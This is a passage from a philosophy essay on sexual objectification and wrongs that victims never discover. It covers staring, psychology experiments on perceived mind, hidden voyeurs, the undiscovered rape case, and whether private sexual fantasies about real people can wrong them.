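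This is mostly convincing as a criticism of the word "denial", though the second step is perhaps the weakest. Statman allows that someone can deny part of something, as long as they reject that part completely. A defender of Nussbaum could then say that the man denies only that the woman's wishes count in this one matter, which he can do without thinking she lacks a will.

A better reply drops the claim that the man who stares denies anything. Statman himself says that treating a woman as if she lacked autonomy fails to show proper respect for it, and he adds in a note that ignoring a fact is much weaker than denying it. Tarasenko-Struc describes a Romeo who looks at Juliet and attends mainly to her body and what it might do for him, while her thoughts, feelings and aims recede into the background. Romeo knows that Juliet is a person and would say so if asked, but he could still go on staring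 at her in this way.

Disregard in this sense cannot be wrong on its own, because surgeons and chess spectators also show it and do nothing wrong. The difference seems to be whether one takes the other person's own view into account. The surgeon has asked the patient, and the chess player has chosen to play in public.

In Tarasenko-Struc's case Heedless Lover, Romeo and Juliet have sex after a date. Both want to, but Romeo is interested only in his own gratification and does not care whether Juliet wants his advances so long as she consents. He has no false beliefs about her, and she need not suffer. Tarasenko-Struc still thinks he treats her wrongly, because he gives her desires no weight in an encounter that was supposed to be about what they both wanted.

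Looking is much less serious than sex, and people who take a train must expect other passengers to look at them. But a man who would stop if he thought the woman minded is different from one who does not care whether she would. She seems to have a complaint against the second man, if only a slight one, even while she is unaware of him. If she then looks up from her book and notices him, it is more natural to say that she discovers her complaint than that it begins at that moment, as anyone who thinks the wrong requires awareness must say. If he sees that she has noticed and keeps staring, he gives her a second complaint, the one Bartky describes.

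### What viewers think about the people they look at

Most psychological experiments on what happens when people focus on someone's body are about the viewer, but a few findings concern the person looked at. *More Than a Body* (Gray, Knobe and colleagues, 2011) mentions an experiment in which women did worse in a maths exam after a man had looked them slowly up and down. This harm presumably depends on the woman noticing the look.

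According to *Seeing Eye to Body* (Heflick and Goldenberg, 2014), people who focus on a woman's physical qualities perceive her as more like an object that lacks a mind. Gray and colleagues suspected this was too simple, because earlier studies had mostly asked about traits such as competence and intelligence. They distinguished agency, the capacity to plan, act and control oneself, from experience, the capacity to feel pain, pleasure and emotion. They predicted that attention to a person's body would lower ratings of agency and raise ratings of experience.

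In their first experiment, 159 people in university dining halls read a short description of a student called Erin or Aaron. Some saw a photograph of the student's face, and others saw the face and upper body. They compared the student's capacities with the average person's on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant equally capable. The average rating for agency was 3.23 when the photograph showed only the face and 2.90 when it included the body. For experience, the averages were 3.38 and 3.65. These differences are about 0.6 and 0.4 standard deviations. The pattern was similar for male and female students, and for male and female participants.

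A larger experiment used two photographs of each of ten adult film performers, which were alike except that the performer was clothed in one and naked in the other. The 527 participants included in the analysis rated the performers lower on agency when naked (2.92) than when clothed (3.26), and slightly higher on experience (3.28 against 3.18). The drop in agency was again a little over half a standard deviation, but the rise in experience was only about a fifth of one.

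The effect also appeared without nudity. In another experiment, 28 people looked at pairs of women's faces and judged one woman in each pair for attractiveness and the other for professionalism. They tended to credit the same woman with less agency and more experience after judging her attractiveness than after judging her professionalism. In a study of 67 people who saw one of three pictures of the same woman, those who saw more suggestive pictures tended to attribute less agency (a correlation of −0.37) and more experience (0.42) to her.

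Gray and colleagues also tested behaviour. Participants believed that they were choosing tasks for a partner in another room, and on 40 occasions one of the options was an uncomfortable electric shock. They saw a photograph of the partner, a man, either shirtless or in his ordinary clothes. The 35 people included in the analysis chose the shock 8.0 times on average for the shirtless man and 13.7 times for the clothed one, a difference of about 0.8 of a standard deviation. (The partner was working with the experimenters and received no shocks.)

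The fall in agency is better established than the rise in experience. In the first experiment, answers to the three questions about experience agreed so poorly that Gray and colleagues dropped the one about hunger. In the study of film performers, agency fell more than experience rose, so participants attributed slightly less mind overall to the naked performers. Other researchers have found that sexualised people are seen as having less agency and less experience, or only less agency. *An Experiencer, An Animal or An Object?* tests these rival predictions with pictures of men and reports that a noticeable erection lowers a man's perceived agency. Gray and colleagues suggest that hostility may explain some of the disagreement, since a brain-imaging study found less activity in regions linked to thinking about minds only among men with hostile sexist attitudes.

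These results support Statman's third step. Participants who looked at a naked stranger rated that person's agency at 2.92, just below the average person's, which does not amount to believing that the stranger has no autonomy. But the results do not count against the reply that a man can disregard a mind he believes in. The experimenters asked everyone to think about what the person in the photograph could do and feel, and a man who disregards a woman's mind is not thinking about that.

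Moral conclusions are also hard to draw from the ratings. Someone who underestimates a stranger's self-control by honest mistake may still treat her well, and a sadist may judge her capacity for pain accurately. The participants who spared the shirtless man were kind to him, but Gray and colleagues point out that protecting people because we see them as bodies can also take away their say in what happens to them.

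### The upside-down photographs

Another group of experiments tested whether people perceive sexualised women as objects in a more literal sense. Most of us are worse at recognising faces and bodies when they are upside down. The usual explanation is that we recognise them by the arrangement of their parts, which inversion disrupts, but recognise many objects piece by piece.

Bernard, Gervais and colleagues (2012), in *Integrating Sexual Objectification With Object Versus Person Recognition*, showed just under 80 people 48 photographs of men and women in swimwear or underwear, half of them upside down. Participants saw each photograph for a quarter of a second and, after a one-second pause, chose between it and its mirror image. They recognised the men better when the photographs were upright, but recognised the women equally well either way. Bernard and colleagues concluded that people perceive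 sexualised men as persons and sexualised women as objects.

The original experiment is hard to interpret because it showed some photographs upright and different ones upside down. Schmidt and Kistemaker, in *The Sexualized-Body-Inversion Hypothesis Revisited*, repeated it with the same arrangement and got almost the same result. When they turned every picture the other way up, the pattern reversed, and only the women were harder to recognise upside down. Schmidt (2015), in *Response*, attributed the original finding to the women's less symmetrical poses, which could make a picture easier to tell from its mirror image. Bernard, Gervais and colleagues (2015), in a *Commentary* on the criticism, restated their finding and cited an exact replication.

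It is also unclear whether the test measures how human something looks to us. Cogoni, Carnaghi and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the mechanisms behind the sexualized-body inversion hypothesis*, found that turning undressed female mannequins upside down affected recognition as much as it did for fully dressed women. If the test did measure how human something looks, this result would mean that an undressed mannequin looks as human as a fully dressed woman.

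The most careful check comes from Zogmaister, Durante and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring objectification through the Body Inversion Paradigm*. They ran three studies with about 100 people each, and every participant saw each photograph both upright and upside down. The first study used the original pictures, the second used new pictures of people in underwear or swimwear, and the third showed the same people fully dressed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

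| Photographs | Men, upright | Men, upside down | Women, upright | Women, upside down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, sexualised | 86 | 79 | 91 | 88 |
| New, sexualised | 87 | 80 | 90 | 81 |
| New, fully dressed | 89 | 86 | 88 | 81 |

With the original photographs, turning a picture the right way up multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.8 for pictures of men and 1.4 for pictures of women. This reproduced the difference between the sexes, although women too were now harder to recognise upside down. With the new sexualised photographs, the odds rose by a factor of about 1.7 for men and 2.2 for women, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zogmaister and colleagues calculated that the evidence from the first study favoured the original difference by roughly five to one, and that the evidence from the second favoured no difference by roughly the same ratio.

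Schmidt's explanation was not supported either, since the difference in the first study remained after Zogmaister and colleagues allowed for asymmetry. The effect of turning pictures over was also not consistently related to how sexualised the photographs were or how sexist the participants were. The same pictures of tall buildings produced a clear effect in one study and none in another. Zogmaister and colleagues conclude that the test is not a valid measure of objectification, though they do not claim to have refuted the hypothesis behind it.

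One experiment they describe avoids the problem of mismatched photographs. Bernard's group showed everyone pictures of sexualised women but first gave half the participants some humanising information about them. Only those participants were worse at recognising the women when the pictures were upside down. If other laboratories could reproduce this with new pictures, it would support Stock's idea that attention to someone's mind affects how we see her. But the result would still concern a quarter of a second of perception, over which nobody has much control, whereas the man on the train has ten minutes to consider whether the woman would mind.

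## The hidden watcher and the unconscious victim: wrongs that are never discovered

The man on the train stares in public, where the woman across the aisle could look up and catch him. Gerald Foos, by his own account, spent several decades watching guests in their rooms at the motel he owned near Denver, and he made sure they could not see him doing it. He told this to the journalist Gay Talese, who published the story in 2016 as *The Voyeur's Motel*. In a blog post about the book, Boonin (2017) reports that Foos repeatedly called his behaviour "harmless" because his guests did not know about it.

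Foos was an unreliable witness. He sold the motel in 1980, for example, and did not own it again for eight years. But Talese saw some of the watching himself when he joined Foos on the viewing platform in January 1980.

Once the book came out, former guests could learn what Foos had done, and thousands of strangers could read about them. In a review carried by the radio station WFDD, the reviewer compares these readers to people who watched the video that a man secretly filmed of the sports journalist Erin Andrews through the peephole of her hotel room in 2008. The reviewer thinks that watching the video is a violation even when someone does it alone and far away. To test Foos's excuse, then, we need a watcher who is never caught and never tells anyone.

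### The perfect voyeur

Doyle (2009), in *Privacy and perfect voyeurism*, argues that covert watching or listening is not wrong if nobody ever discovers or publicises it. He calls this perfect voyeurism. He thinks voyeurism that someone detects or publicises can do grave harm, and to that extent deserves severe punishment.

Doyle admits that the contrary intuition is stubborn. Someone who agrees with him might say that we are still reacting to the risk of discovery. But our reaction to a risk can fade once we learn that there was none. Suppose a man drives drunk and hurts nobody. We blame him for the risk he took, but most of the blame disappears if we learn that he was on a private track with no one for miles around. But we don't think much better of the man behind the vent when we learn that nobody could ever have caught him.

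Doyle also considers several explanations of what is wrong with perfect voyeurism and finds that none of them works. One, from the philosopher Stanley Benn, is that a hidden watcher deceives people about their own situation. A couple who believe they are alone decide what to do based on that belief, which the watcher has secretly made false. This objection is reasonable, but people are often mistaken about their situation, and it is not obvious why this mistake should matter so much if it has no consequences.

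The philosopher John Draeger thinks voyeurism is troubling even without harm or deceit, because people can use complex social conventions to show disrespect. His main example is the legend of Lady Godiva, who rode naked through Coventry while all the townspeople except Peeping Tom stayed indoors and kept their eyes off her. Godiva was in the street, so Tom could see her without breaking in anywhere. *To See and Be Seen*, an article on the law of voyeurism and exhibitionism, points out that Godiva could not be an exhibitionist if Tom were a voyeur, though her body is equally visible either way.

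Similarly, suppose a life model agrees to let a class of students look at her naked body for two hours. Afterwards, one of them watches through a gap in a screen while she dresses. She can still object, even though he sees less than he has already seen. The problem seems to be that she agreed to let him look during the class but not while she dressed, since it cannot be what he finds out about her.

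Conventions explain why one look is acceptable and the other is not, but breaking a convention in secret is often innocent. Someone who eats with his fingers when alone insults nobody. So Draeger needs to explain why this convention matters even when nobody sees it broken. The reason presumably has to do with people deciding for themselves who may look at them.

### An assault that the victim never discovers

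Gardner and Shute (2000), in *The Wrongness of Rape*, describe a much more serious case. A man rapes a woman who is unconscious. He does not physically injure her, she never learns of it, and he dies in an unrelated accident immediately afterwards without telling anyone. Her life goes on exactly as it would have otherwise. Gardner and Shute conclude that the rape is harmless but still a grave wrong against her.

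Gardner and Shute support the intuition that rape is wrong even if the victim never learns of it with an argument. They argue that, apart from physical injury, most of the harm that rape does depends on how the victim judges what has happened to her. She may feel humiliated, or stop trusting men. If these reactions were what made the rape wrong, there would have been nothing wrong for her to react to, and we would have to call her irrational. Gardner and Shute find this insulting as well as false. The act must therefore be wrong before she reacts, and it is still wrong if she never finds out. Tarasenko-Struc makes a similar point about the humiliation of a catcall, but the wrong he describes requires the victim's awareness, while the wrong of rape, on their account, does not.

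Freedman (2021), in *Rethinking the Wrong of Rape*, denies that the case is harmless. She argues that Gardner and Shute have an outdated idea of trauma. Much trauma is an automatic response of the central nervous system to a threat and does not depend on the victim's judgements. Freedman calls the resulting damage "threat-circuitry harm" and thinks the wrong of rape consists in it.

If she is right about trauma, Gardner and Shute's argument covers less than they suppose, because an automatic bodily response, like a bruise, doesn't need a reason. But victims also feel outrage and betrayal, which do seem to need one. We can also stipulate that the woman's nervous system did not register the assault. That may or may not be medically possible, but it would hardly make the man's act permissible.

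Other critics accept that the case is possible but doubt that it tells us much about rape in general. According to Freedman, Statman considers it the exception and not the paradigm, and Victor Tadros says of domestic abuse that a few harmless cases should not make us think that trauma is peripheral to it. Their doubt is a good reason not to base a whole theory of rape on one strange example, but it matters less here, because a single clear case is enough to show that a person can be wronged without knowing it.

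### Sheer use

Gardner and Shute reject the explanation that the man wrongs the woman because her body belongs to her. They compare the rape with an equally undetected burglary. An estate agent lets himself into a client's house, takes old clothes that the client has long forgotten, and gives them to a charity shop. The client never finds out and would have had no use for the clothes. The agent still violates his rights, but on Gardner and Shute's view only because everyone benefits from a system in which owners decide what happens to their things. If a woman owned her body in this way, the rapist could point out that she was not using it at the time. We could refute him by replying that it was not his to use, but we would then be conceding that a body is the sort of thing that exists to be useful.

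Gardner and Shute take their own explanation from Kant. Useful things are valuable because they are useful to people. This explanation is complete only if people have some other kind of value, since otherwise we would have to ask what people are useful for. To use a person without respecting that other value is to treat her as a thing, and her living body is part of her, not a possession. The undiscovered rape is the "sheer use" of a person, which is what Gardner and Shute mean by objectification.

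On this account, the wrong does not depend on anyone's perception. The victim does not know about the rape, and Gardner and Shute add that the rapist need not see her as an object either. He might think of women as childlike creatures who need a knight in armour, and still treat one of them as a thing. What counts as sheer use depends partly on what acts mean in a society. Sexual penetration stands, perhaps too romantically, for the closest possible union of two people, and the rapist turns this meaning against his victim regardless of his intentions. This is close to the endorsement claim, except that the meaning lies in the act rather than in his attitude.

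Gardner and Shute's account is weakest on consent. They think that a sex worker's client typically uses her as a thing, and acts wrongly, even when she genuinely agrees. But they do not think he wrongs *her*, or at least not as a rapist does, because her consent permits it. If so, use alone cannot explain why the unconscious woman has a complaint. She has one because the man violated what they call her right to sexual autonomy, which is a right to decide. They do connect use with this right, since they think people have the right because it protects their value as persons. Freedman notes that John Stanton-Ife has criticised them along these lines, and that Gardner later put less weight on sheer use, though he still located the wrong in objectification.

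### Ripstein and Owens on harmless wrongs

The trespasser who naps in a stranger's bed objectifies nobody, but he too does something that only another person could have permitted. In *Beyond the Harm Principle*, Ripstein (2006) argues against John Stuart Mill's view that society may restrict what people do only to prevent harm to others. Mill also wrote that each individual is sovereign over his own body and mind. Ripstein thinks anyone who takes this seriously should replace the harm principle with a sovereignty principle.

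Ripstein's idea is roughly that nobody may use what is yours for purposes you have not agreed to. The trespasser breaks this rule although he leaves you no worse off. The rule also explains why a competitor who opens a shop next to yours and charges less does not wrong you, even if he ruins you, since he uses nothing of yours.

In later work Ripstein writes of authority instead of sovereignty. When you decide what others may do with your body or property, he says, your decision settles how they ought to treat it rather than reporting some independent fact. Gardner, in *Ripstein on Private Authority*, replies that we can still ask why anyone should have this kind of authority. For property, he thinks the answer is that things go better overall when owners decide, even though some leave perfectly good houses empty. An owner may then have a complaint that serves no interest of his own, even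 though the reason for giving him that right concerns people's interests.

Foos is an awkward case for Ripstein, because looking at someone does not obviously use her body or her belongings. Ripstein could perhaps say that Foos intruded on a room that was the guests' for the night. But Peeping Tom did not intrude on anything, so Ripstein's principle seems to imply that he did not wrong Godiva.

Owens proposes that we have a special kind of interest. Most of our interests concern what happens, such as whether we are comfortable or who touches us. Owens thinks we also have normative interests, which concern what people owe each other and what they are allowed to do. One of these is what Owens (2011), in *The possibility of consent*, calls a permissive interest. Applied to the trespasser, his explanation goes like this:

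1. It is good for you that entering your home wrongs you unless you say otherwise. This is different from its being good for you that people stay out.
2. You can have this power only where there is a social practice of recognising it.
3. Where there is such a practice, anyone who enters without your permission wrongs you.
4. The trespasser therefore wrongs you, whether or not his nap is bad for you in any way.

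The trespasser does not set back even your permissive interest. That interest is in having trespassing *count* as a wrong, which it still does while he sleeps in your bed. The review of Owens's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews makes the same point about promises. A spendthrift promises to repay a friend, who never believes him and does not care about the money. He is still bound to repay it, because the friend has an interest in being able to bind him, and that interest does not depend on getting paid.

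Owens's theory fits the case of the life model well. Only what she has permitted differs between the class and the screen, and on his view that difference is enough to wrong her.

Healey objects that the explanation is empty. He imagines Sally, who says that a man wrongs a stranger on another continent by singing a nursery rhyme, because the stranger has an interest in his not singing it. Sally has explained nothing until she shows how the singing makes the stranger's life worse. Owens likewise has to show that our lives go better because trespassing counts as a wrong, apart from any peace or security this brings us. Bennett (2015), in *A Review of David Owens, Shaping the Normative Landscape*, raises the related doubt that it may be good for people to act as though they had certain obligations even if they don't have them.

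Owens's reliance on social practice is harder to accept in the case of rape. As Healey points out, it commits him to saying that rape, considered apart from the harm it does, wrongs someone only where there is a suitable convention. Many legal systems once exempted husbands from the law of rape, and we would not conclude that their wives had less to complain of. Owens can answer that a husband who rapes his wife also sets back her ordinary interest in controlling what happens to her body, an interest that does not depend on convention. But if a rapist sets back that interest even when the woman is unconscious and never finds out, her case is not a bare wronging, and we do not need a permissive interest to explain it.

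The Notre Dame reviewer and Healey offer less ambitious explanations. The reviewer suggests that social rules are bound to be too coarse to fit every situation, so following them will sometimes benefit nobody. For example, a father who has lost interest in his grown-up children ought to keep in touch with them even if they don't care either. Healey suggests that people's interests explain the rule against trespass even when breaking it sets back none of those interests. He develops this idea using T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, which holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. You could reasonably reject a principle that let strangers use your bed whenever they liked, because you have interests in privacy and autonomy.

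### Whether unfelt wrongs are harms after all

Boonin rejects Foos's excuse at an earlier point. He thinks Foos relied on the saying that what you don't know can't hurt you, and that the saying is false. Few people would deny that it is false when the unknown thing has effects, as a secret rumour does. The case of the perfect voyeur's guests is harder, because their lives would have been the same if he had never looked.

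One way to defend the claim that unfelt harm is possible is to say that a life goes worse when a person's important wishes about it go unfulfilled. The guests wanted privacy and did not get it. This account needs some restriction, since otherwise I am harmed whenever my old school loses a match I never hear about, but a wish for privacy does at least concern one's own life. The larger difficulty is the occasional guest who would have enjoyed being watched. Foos frustrated no wish of that guest's, but he still never asked and had no reason to think this guest was different from the others.

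In an essay in The Point, Lowry Pressly suggests another kind of unfelt harm. Other people's views of us help make us who we are, so a hacker who secretly reads everything you type settles something about you that you had left open. If she sees that you love graffiti, you can no longer be someone who doesn't, at least to her. This may be true, but it doesn't explain why secret watching is wrong. A friend who finds your drawings by accident settles just as much without wronging you, and the student behind the screen wrongs the model while learning almost nothing new about her.

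One reply is that the trespasser sets back an interest in control. This reply would also apply to the guests and the unconscious woman, and Healey has some sympathy with it in the case of sexual relationships.

But if the guests are worse off only in that Foos did what they had not permitted, calling this a harm adds little to saying that he wronged them. Gardner and Shute also distrust the urge to find a harm in the undiscovered rape, because finding one suggests that the woman is now somehow spoiled, which is how people used to talk about "fallen women".

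Pressly's essay begins with a scene from Krzysztof Kieślowski's film *Three Colors: Red* that shows what we lose by treating wronging and harming as the same thing. A young woman, Valentine, discovers that a retired judge listens in on his neighbours' telephone calls. Disgusted, she goes to warn one of the neighbours, but when she sees his wife and daughter she decides to say nothing, because the truth might break up the family. Valentine thinks the judge has already wronged this man but that she can still save him from harm. Her decision makes sense if harm has its everyday meaning, but if the eavesdropping was itself a harm, we need another word for what she is trying to prevent.

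### Rooms, bodies and images

People can therefore suffer a wrong that they never learn about. It is less certain that objectification itself is such a wrong, because in most of these cases someone also crosses a boundary. The judge wrongs his neighbours even though he has no sexual interest in their calls. Foos and the man on the train both look at strangers' bodies without their knowledge, but Foos's guests have a serious complaint and the woman on the train has at most a slight one. The obvious difference is that the guests were in their bedrooms.

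The case of the unconscious woman is better evidence, because the man treats her as a thing for sexual use, and it is hard to describe what he does without saying so. Even here, his act involves her body, but contact alone does not make it so serious, as Gardner and Shute acknowledge when they contrast rape with shaking someone's hand without consent. Sexual contact must be special in some way. Morgan, in *The Distinct Wrong of Sexual Attacks*, worries that saying this may bring back a traditional and misogynist view of women's sexuality, and looks for an explanation that does not.

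These differences matter for pictures. If Foos had filmed his guests, he would have had to spy on them to do it, so anyone who objected to the spying could also object to the film. But a man who draws a woman from memory, or alters a photograph that she has published, doesn't enter her room or touch her. Ripstein could condemn him only by showing that he uses something of hers. Owens's theory is easier to extend, since a social practice could in principle give people authority over almost anything, and Kirkpatrick applies it to images. But anyone who extends the theory must still show that people have the authority in question. Showing that it would be convenient isn't enough, since it would also be convenient to have authority over what other people think about us, and hardly anyone believes that we do.

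## The private sexual fantasy about a real person

Suppose a man often fantasises about having sex with a woman who works in his office. He tells nobody, draws and writes nothing, and treats her exactly as he would otherwise. He hasn't spied on her as Foos spied on his guests, and unlike the man on the train he isn't looking at her. She will never find out. If he does anything wrong, it must be because of how he sees her in his imagination, or because he endorses treating her as a sexual object by imagining her this way.

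In the Sermon on the Mount, Jesus says that a man who looks at a woman lustfully has already committed adultery with her in his heart. In *Double-Standard Moralism*, Cecchinato (2023) cites this as an example of holding imagination to the same standards as conduct, and rejects that approach. Video game players try to kill as many people as they can in the game, and hardly anyone thinks they should be ashamed. But most people object to someone who routinely fantasises about cruelty to children, so Cecchinato concludes that imagination has rules, though looser ones than real life. Cecchinato also warns against generalising from imaginings that involve real people, because we may be reacting to the real part. In the office case, the real part is what matters, because the woman exists and might object.

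### Sher's case for leaving thoughts alone

In *A Wild West of the Mind* (2021), the philosopher George Sher argues that no belief, attitude or fantasy is morally forbidden, however nasty, so long as we don't act on it. He allows that a fantasy can reflect badly on someone's character and that a belief can be irrational, but he denies that it is wrong to have either. Stephen Kershnar (2008) discusses the question of character in a paper on rape fantasies and virtue.

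Sher spends much of his book rejecting possible reasons for forbidding thoughts. A fantasy might lead someone to act on it, or slip out in conversation, but Sher thinks the risk is never quite high enough to make the fantasy itself impermissible. Swenson (2023), in *Risky Thoughts*, replies that some thoughts may be wrong because they are too risky. Sher also argues that a thought's viciousness is not a strong enough reason to avoid it, and that neither Kant's moral theory nor Scanlon's convincingly justifies forbidding any thought because of its content.

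Sher also has two positive arguments, which *The Sheriff in Our Minds* (Director 2022) sets out and criticises. One is that rules against thoughts have no clear boundaries. A rule against shooting someone covers an act that begins with a decision and ends with the shot. A rule against thinking about shooting him would spread "like dye poured into water", because each thought leads to others and we have little control over which ones. The man in the office might have to stop thinking about the Christmas party, or his colleague's voice, in case either started the fantasy. Sher believes that people who policed themselves like this would know less about themselves and have duller inner lives.

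Sher's other argument is that each mind is a world of its own. The people in our thoughts are "only shadow people", and nobody can have obligations to a shadow. On this view, the man's fantasy involves only a shadow of his colleague, so he can't wrong her with it.

### Director's replies

Director answers the first argument by saying that rules against actions spread too. If Smith knows that driving down Jones's street will send him into a murderous rage, he should not drive there, though it would otherwise be fine. Likewise, a faithful husband may avoid fantasising about an attractive coworker because he knows he would soon be fantasising about other women. Director accepts that thoughts may lead to other thoughts more easily than actions lead to other actions, but considers this a difference of degree. He discusses only fantasies that people choose to indulge, like the one in the office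 case, not intrusive thoughts or images that pop into someone's head.

Director argues against the view that these fantasies are about shadow people rather than real ones. If we asked people whom they were thinking about, Director says, they would name the real person. This is surely right, but it doesn't show that they are doing anything *to* that person. A historian who thinks about Napoleon is thinking about the real Napoleon but has no effect on him.

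Director therefore needs to show that a thought can affect someone who never learns of it. He compares two men with similar lives. Chris's friends often think well of him, while Alastair's friends constantly fantasise about stealing his money and killing him in grotesque ways, though they will never act on these fantasies, mention them to each other or let him find out. Director concludes that Alastair's life is going worse than Chris's, and that his friends are harming him by frustrating his reasonable desire that they think well of him.

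Alastair seems worse off, but perhaps only because these people are not really his friends. (Director later accuses them of "gossiping" about him, although in his example they never speak about it.) The man in the office may like his colleague and admire her work, so his fantasies need not frustrate her desire to be well thought of. She may also have a specific wish not to feature in anyone's sexual fantasies. But if frustrating that wish is what harms her, the same fantasy would be harmless if she didn't mind it, and he has no idea whether she would mind.

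Another of Director's arguments does not depend on harm. Director imagines Smith, who hates Jews and thinks to himself that the Holocaust was justified. In a second version, Smith says it aloud on top of an empty mountain, where nobody will ever hear him. It is hard to see why moving his lips should make a moral difference. Director thinks it is also wrong to tell a Holocaust joke in an empty room, or to vote for Hitler in 1933 knowing that the vote will change nothing and nobody will find out. He explains these cases with a principle he calls Endorsement: "It is prima facie wrong to endorse morally wrong ideas or agents." ("Prima facie" means that an excuse or a weightier reason can defeat the wrong.) He adds that John Corvino's essay "Naughty Fantasies" takes a similar view.

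Director also argues against Sher that an innocent thought could never make an act worse. A boxer who punches a Jewish opponent partly out of hatred acts worse than one who only wants to win, so Director concludes that the hatred must already be wrong. But innocent things can make wrongs worse. Telling a joke isn't wrong in itself, yet interrupting a funeral with a joke is worse than interrupting it with a cough.

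The Endorsement principle does not depend on that objection, since Director defends it as the best explanation of our intuitions about cases like the joke and the vote. It is plausible and close to the endorsement claim about objectification. It does not settle whether the endorser wrongs anyone in particular, and it does not imply that people do wrong merely by thinking about something. As Director says, someone writing about why rape is wrong has to think about rape. So the man in the office violates the principle only if he endorses something wrong when he fantasises.

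### Whether fantasies can wrong people as beliefs might

Basu and Schroeder (2018), in *Doxastic Wronging*, argue that we can wrong people just by what we believe about them. Suppose you have struggled with alcohol for years but have been sober for eight months. You come home from a reception, proud that you didn't drink, and your wife smells wine that a guest spilled on your sleeve. You can see in her eyes that she thinks you have been drinking, and you feel hurt. If she apologised for the look on her face or for not checking first, but still believed you had been drinking, you would not be satisfied. Basu and Schroeder infer that the belief itself wrongs you, and they say the same about racist beliefs.

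One objection is that we cannot choose our beliefs, so blaming your wife for hers is like blaming a tornado for hitting your house. Another is that she has good evidence, and people do not normally owe an apology for something they have adequate justification for. Basu and Schroeder reply to both by arguing that moral considerations affect what it is reasonable to believe. *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* rejects their view and argues that no belief is a wrong in itself, though some related ideas are worth keeping.

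Both objections are weaker against fantasies than against beliefs. The man in the office can stop fantasising whenever he likes, whereas your wife cannot decide to believe you. Evidence also cannot justify his fantasy, because nobody fantasises on the basis of evidence.

The reasons for thinking that beliefs can wrong people mostly do not apply to fantasies. *Belief, blame, and inquiry* (2023) explains the wrong partly by the connection between belief and blame, and partly by the fact that forming a belief closes inquiry, as when your wife reaches a conclusion about what you did. A man who imagines that his colleague is secretly in love with him has not closed any inquiry into whether she is, and he doesn't blame her for anything. If he starts to believe it, he may wrong her, but he is then doing more than fantasising.

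Marušić and White (2018) observe in *How Can Beliefs Wrong?* that we care a great deal about how other people think of us, and that we have expectations about how we should figure in their "thought and judgment". A woman can reasonably expect a colleague to judge her work on its merits, even in private. It is less clear that she can expect him never to think of her in any other way. What people can expect presumably depends on the relationship, so a wife might have a stronger claim over her husband's daydreams than his colleague does.

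### Imagining something and approving of it

In *Fantasies and autonomy*, Pruss (2008) argues that fantasising about something involves a positive attitude towards it, not just considering it as a possibility. He thinks this attitude is enough to make it wrong to fantasise about something bad, such as being cruel to someone. If he is right, such a fantasy is wrong whether or not the fantasist also approves of the cruelty.

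But someone can enjoy the thought of something without approving of it, or even wanting it. *It's nice and wise to fantasize* accepts that fantasies always come with a positive feeling, but gives the example of someone who imagines an affair with a married colleague without wanting one.

McCormick (2020), in *The Value of a Free and Wandering Mind*, calls such cases pure fantasies. These are pleasant mental images strung together in a rough story, without hope or desire. A child who pretends to be an elephant does not hope to become one. McCormick suggests imagining a genie who offers to make the fantasy real. You would welcome the offer if you hoped for what you were imagining, but you would decline it for some fantasies. She compares the pleasure to that of looking at a painting without wanting to take it home. She thinks pure fantasies are like dreams, and that we should not treat them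 even as evidence of bad character. Her view is more permissive than Sher's, but it covers far fewer thoughts.

One might doubt that any fantasy is as pure as this. McCormick quotes the philosopher Jerome Neu, who thinks a thought counts as a fantasy only if it has a particular kind of motive. But someone can have a motive for fantasising without desiring what they imagine. The man in the office may imagine an affair because he is bored or lonely, and be relieved that he isn't having one.

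Hershfield (2009), in *The Ethics of Sexual Fantasy*, gives a more theoretical reason for separating fantasies from desires. It relies on the idea that mental states can have a direction of fit. If I believe there is milk in the fridge and there isn't, my belief is mistaken, because beliefs should fit the world. If I want there to be milk and there isn't, my desire is not mistaken, and the world would have to change to satisfy it. Hershfield's argument, applied to the office case, runs roughly as follows:

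1. Beliefs, desires and intentions each have a direction of fit, so there are conditions that would make them true or satisfy them.
2. The contents of sexual fantasies have no direction of fit. The man's fantasy is not false because his colleague has no interest in him, and it does not remain unsatisfied because they never have an affair.
3. His fantasy therefore does not express a belief, desire or intention, and can operate independently of the ones he has.

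This would help explain how people can enjoy imagining things they would hate in real life. Todd (2012), in *Imagination, Fantasy, and Sexual Desire*, makes the related proposal that pornography can engage imaginings that resemble desires without being desires.

The second step is the doubtful one. Someone who misses an absent lover and imagines their reunion seems to be imagining exactly what she wants, and will be disappointed if it never happens. Hershfield could reply that this person has both a fantasy and a desire, and that only the desire goes unsatisfied. That seems a good reply, but it means the argument shows only that we can't infer the desire from the fantasy, not that a fantasist lacks the desire. The same caution applies to endorsement, since a man may enjoy imagining something whether or not he thinks it acceptable.

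### Fantasies that feed desires

Even if a fantasy doesn't express a bad desire, it might help to create one. Bartel and Cremaldi (*'It's Just a Story'*, 2017) criticise Brandon Cooke's claim that imagining something immoral in fiction is beyond criticism because it does not endorse the immoral thing. They argue that people who use rape-fantasy pornography are often "trying on" a desire. If it is wrong to desire rape, they say, it is also wrong to cultivate that desire, and for some people the fantasy cultivates it.

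In an OUPblog post, Bartel and Cremaldi distinguish a fleeting image of kicking your boss in the shins from a fantasy you return to, refine and relish. They think the second kind probably reflects a real desire and risks strengthening it. A reader comments that fantasies may instead release a desire, and that we would have to know whether we were feeding the desire or releasing it. Neither the post nor the comment offers any evidence on this psychological question.

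The argument also applies only when the desire is immoral. If the man and his colleague are both single and he comes to want an affair that she would also want, his desire is not wrong. If he repeatedly imagines forcing himself on her and starts wanting to, he has a good reason to stop imagining it. But Bartel and Cremaldi describe satisfying an immoral desire in fantasy as an injustice to *ourselves*, and that injustice would not give his colleague grounds for complaint.

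### Fantasies and oppression

In *Imagining in Oppressive Contexts, or, What's Wrong with Blackface?*, Zheng and Stear (2023) think that some imaginings are wrong even if they neither cause harm nor endorse anything. They compare two songs. Portsmouth football fans sing that supporters of their rivals Southampton must surrender or die. In 2015, a video showed members of an American fraternity singing about lynching black people and never letting them join. Even if neither group means what it sings and nobody suffers as a result, the second song still seems wrong, while the first does not.

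Zheng and Stear attribute the difference to oppression, which they define as a system of connected disadvantages that a social group faces across most areas of life, including ideas and stereotypes that make those disadvantages look natural. Black people in the United States face such a system, but Southampton fans do not. Someone who plays with one of these stereotypes without rejecting it takes part in the system and helps make that view of the group common. Zheng and Stear compare this to walkers wearing a path across a meadow. A stereotype can also license mistreatment in a particular setting, as when one sexist joke at work makes another acceptable.

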